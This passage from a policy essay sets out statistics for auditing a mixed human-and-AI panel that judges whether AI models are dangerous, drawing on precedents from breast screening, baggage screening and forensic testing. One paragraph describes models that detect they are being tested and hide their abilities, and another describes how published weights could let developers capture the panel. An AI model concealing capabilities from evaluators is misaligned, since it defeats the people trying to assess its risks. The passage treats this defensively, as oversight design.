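Every year the organiser mixes 40 known cases, half of them dangerous, with the 40 real ones. Some of the known cases involve older models that have since gone through the full exercise, and others involve models that a separate team has secretly trained to have the dangerous skill. All twelve assessors judge the same cases, so their scores are comparable. There is a precedent in UK breast screening, where human readers judge sets of 60 known cases as part of their quality checks. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer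 screening* reports on an AI system that read 600 cases from these sets.

Airports also hide known cases among real ones, using a computer to add stored images of weapons to the X-ray images of some bags. Without these, screeners would get almost no practice or feedback, because real bombs are so rare. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require this and that airports use the results to identify weak screeners.

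Hiding the test cases matters because people may work differently when they know they are being tested. Forensic laboratories traditionally use open tests, which may exaggerate accuracy for this reason, according to *Blind testing in firearms*. The Houston Forensic Science Center added blind tests in six of its sections. Staff first studied how evidence normally reached each section so that the invented cases would look real (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Kalkar and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI evaluators.

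Assessors should see a few known cases again a year later, in a new form, to check whether their standards have moved. Schipper (2026) gives a small example in *Eight reports, one bar*. He judged eight reports in an AI safety competition and wrote down what he was looking for before he started, but a script still showed that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level.

### How many cases the audit needs

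The main obstacle is the number of cases. Suppose the auditor wants to tell whether one assessor is more competent than another, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If their competences are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and they judge separate sets of cases, each of them must judge about

$$m=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

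The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. For competences of 0.8 and 0.9, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196.

| Competences to tell apart | Cases per assessor |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 196 |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 290 |
| 0.85 and 0.9 | 682 |

When two assessors judge the same cases, shared errors slightly reduce the number of cases needed to compare their accuracy, because the difficulty of each case affects both scores and partly cancels out. If their errors have a correlation of 0.23, about 150 cases are enough to tell an accuracy of 0.8 from one of 0.9.

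At 40 known cases a year, collecting 196 takes five years. To compare how well two assessors catch dangerous models, the auditor needs 196 dangerous cases, which take ten years to collect. Only four of the 40 real models each year would be dangerous, so collecting 196 dangerous cases from real models alone would take 49 years. If one model in 1,000 would cause an actual catastrophe, the panel would see one of these about every 25 years.

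Testing human experts is also slow. If a case file takes a day to read, an expert needs most of a working year to read 200 known cases. An AI assessor could read them all in an afternoon, so the auditor can rank the AI models much sooner than the people. But the auditor has to start again whenever a developer replaces one of the models.

The same imbalance appears in breast screening, even with far more data. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, radiologists found about 1.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations. They caught 69.9% of cancers (95% interval 61.7% to 77.3%). The AI system cleared 93.0% of healthy women (95% interval 92.9% to 93.2%). The figures imply about 90,000 examinations but only about 140 cancers. Even a large programme can therefore produce a very precise estimate of false alarms but only a rough estimate of misses.

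A perfect record on a few dangerous cases is weak evidence that a panel rarely misses them. If the panel catches all 20 dangerous cases in its first year, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. It would have to catch about 300 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

A short test can still identify very weak assessors. The regulator reviews anyone who gets 26 or fewer of the year's 40 known cases right. An assessor with competence 0.6 has a 79% chance of scoring that low, compared with 2% for one with competence 0.8. Tests are suited to this kind of screening. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to calibration checks on an instrument, because passing doesn't guarantee accurate work in the field, but failing undermines any claim to accuracy.

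### What the auditor calculates

After two years, the auditor has 80 models whose true status is known, 40 of them dangerous. The auditor reports the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately for each assessor and for the panel, with confidence intervals. An assessor who missed six of the 40 dangerous models has a miss rate of 15%, with an interval from about 7% to 29%. If the panel missed two of the 40, its miss rate is 5%, with an interval from about 1% to 17%.

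These rates may overstate the panel's performance. Known and real cases together contain 24 dangerous models out of 80 each year, three times the expected base rate. Assessors who get used to finding danger may say "alert" more readily than they would if only one model in ten were dangerous.

To measure correlations, the auditor can start by counting how many of the twelve assessors were wrong about each dangerous model, since 40 dangerous cases are too few to judge any of the 66 pairs of assessors individually. If the assessors are equally competent at 0.8 and err independently, this count has a variance of 12 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.92. An average correlation of *r* between their errors multiplies the variance by 1 + 11*r*. If the observed variance is 6.8, about 3.5 times as large, then *r* is about 0.23 and the panel has about 3.4 effective votes. The auditor repeats the calculation for safe models,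 and separately for the human and AI assessors. If the five AI assessors have little more than one effective vote between them, the regulator should replace some of them with people or a different kind of test.

Finally, the auditor recounts past votes under other thresholds and weights, which requires only the sealed verdicts. The cost is again calculated for 1,000 models, with a base rate of 10%.

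| Alerts needed | Dangerous models missed, out of 40 | Safe models flagged, out of 40 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 373 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 430 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 613 |

The recount and the measured correlation both support a threshold of four, since an *r* of 0.23 corresponds to the hidden correlation of 0.4 in the earlier table. But both results come partly from the same 40 dangerous cases. If the panel had missed one more of them with a threshold of four, the cost would have been 498 and five would have looked better. The regulator could reasonably wait another year before changing the rule, though it can rule out six with more confidence.

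### Objections to a fixed rule

One objection to testing assessors on known cases is that those cases come from the past, while the worst dangers will be new. Yan Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, report that UK breast-screening tests reflect readers' performance in real life. But next year's cancers will resemble last year's, whereas an AI model's next dangerous ability may resemble nothing in the test. It helps to add every new incident to the known cases, and to report results by type of danger so that nobody mistakes skill at spotting hacking tools for skill at spotting manipulation. The auditor can also test the panel on a type of danger that none of the earlier cases covered. These steps don't fully answer the objection, so there is good reason to use the test mainly to remove weak assessors and to be slow to give high scorers more weight.

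Assessors, human or AI, may also recognise the known cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some of the images projected at airports look artificial. Each year, the auditor can ask the assessors to guess which of the 80 cases were tests. Someone guessing at random would get 50 or more right less than 2% of the time, so a score of 50 or more suggests that the known cases need to be better disguised.

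The problem is worse if the model under review recognises that it is being tested and hides what it can do. The EU's code of practice lists this ability as a possible source of risk and asks developers to use techniques that make such deception less likely. No voting rule can correct for the deception, since all twelve assessors would be reading the same misleading results. The regulator can require at least two kinds of evidence from different teams, and re-examine any model that the panel clears unanimously based on one test.

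Published weights could help outsiders manipulate the panel. With equal weights and a threshold of five, a developer would have to control eight of the twelve assessors to be sure of blocking an alert. If three assessors had double weight and an alert took six of the 15 votes, controlling seven assessors, including those three, would be enough. The cap on weights therefore keeps this danger small. Assessors might also study for the test that sets their weights, which is a reason to publish the method but keep the cases secret.

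The last objection is that setting a threshold is a political choice, because it depends on how much harm the public should risk to avoid delaying a useful product. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers already make such choices when they decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Under the EU's code, developers also write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

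Any threshold implies a view about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so dropping the formula would not remove the political choice. In the constructed example, if errors are independent, a threshold of five is best when a miss is between 144 and 2,304 times as bad as a false alarm. If errors have a hidden correlation of 0.4, that range falls to between 16 and 30 times. Someone who sees only "five out of twelve" can't tell which view the regulator holds. Publishing the ratio of 50 lets critics dispute it. The regulator can also publish which past decisions would have changed if the ratio had been 20 or 200.

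A single ratio still doesn't show who is harmed by each kind of error. A false alarm mainly hurts the developer and its customers, while a miss may hurt people who never used the model. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not decide which risks justify intervention. For the same reason, evaluators should not set this ratio. The regulator should set it after a public consultation, and the legislature should be able to change it.
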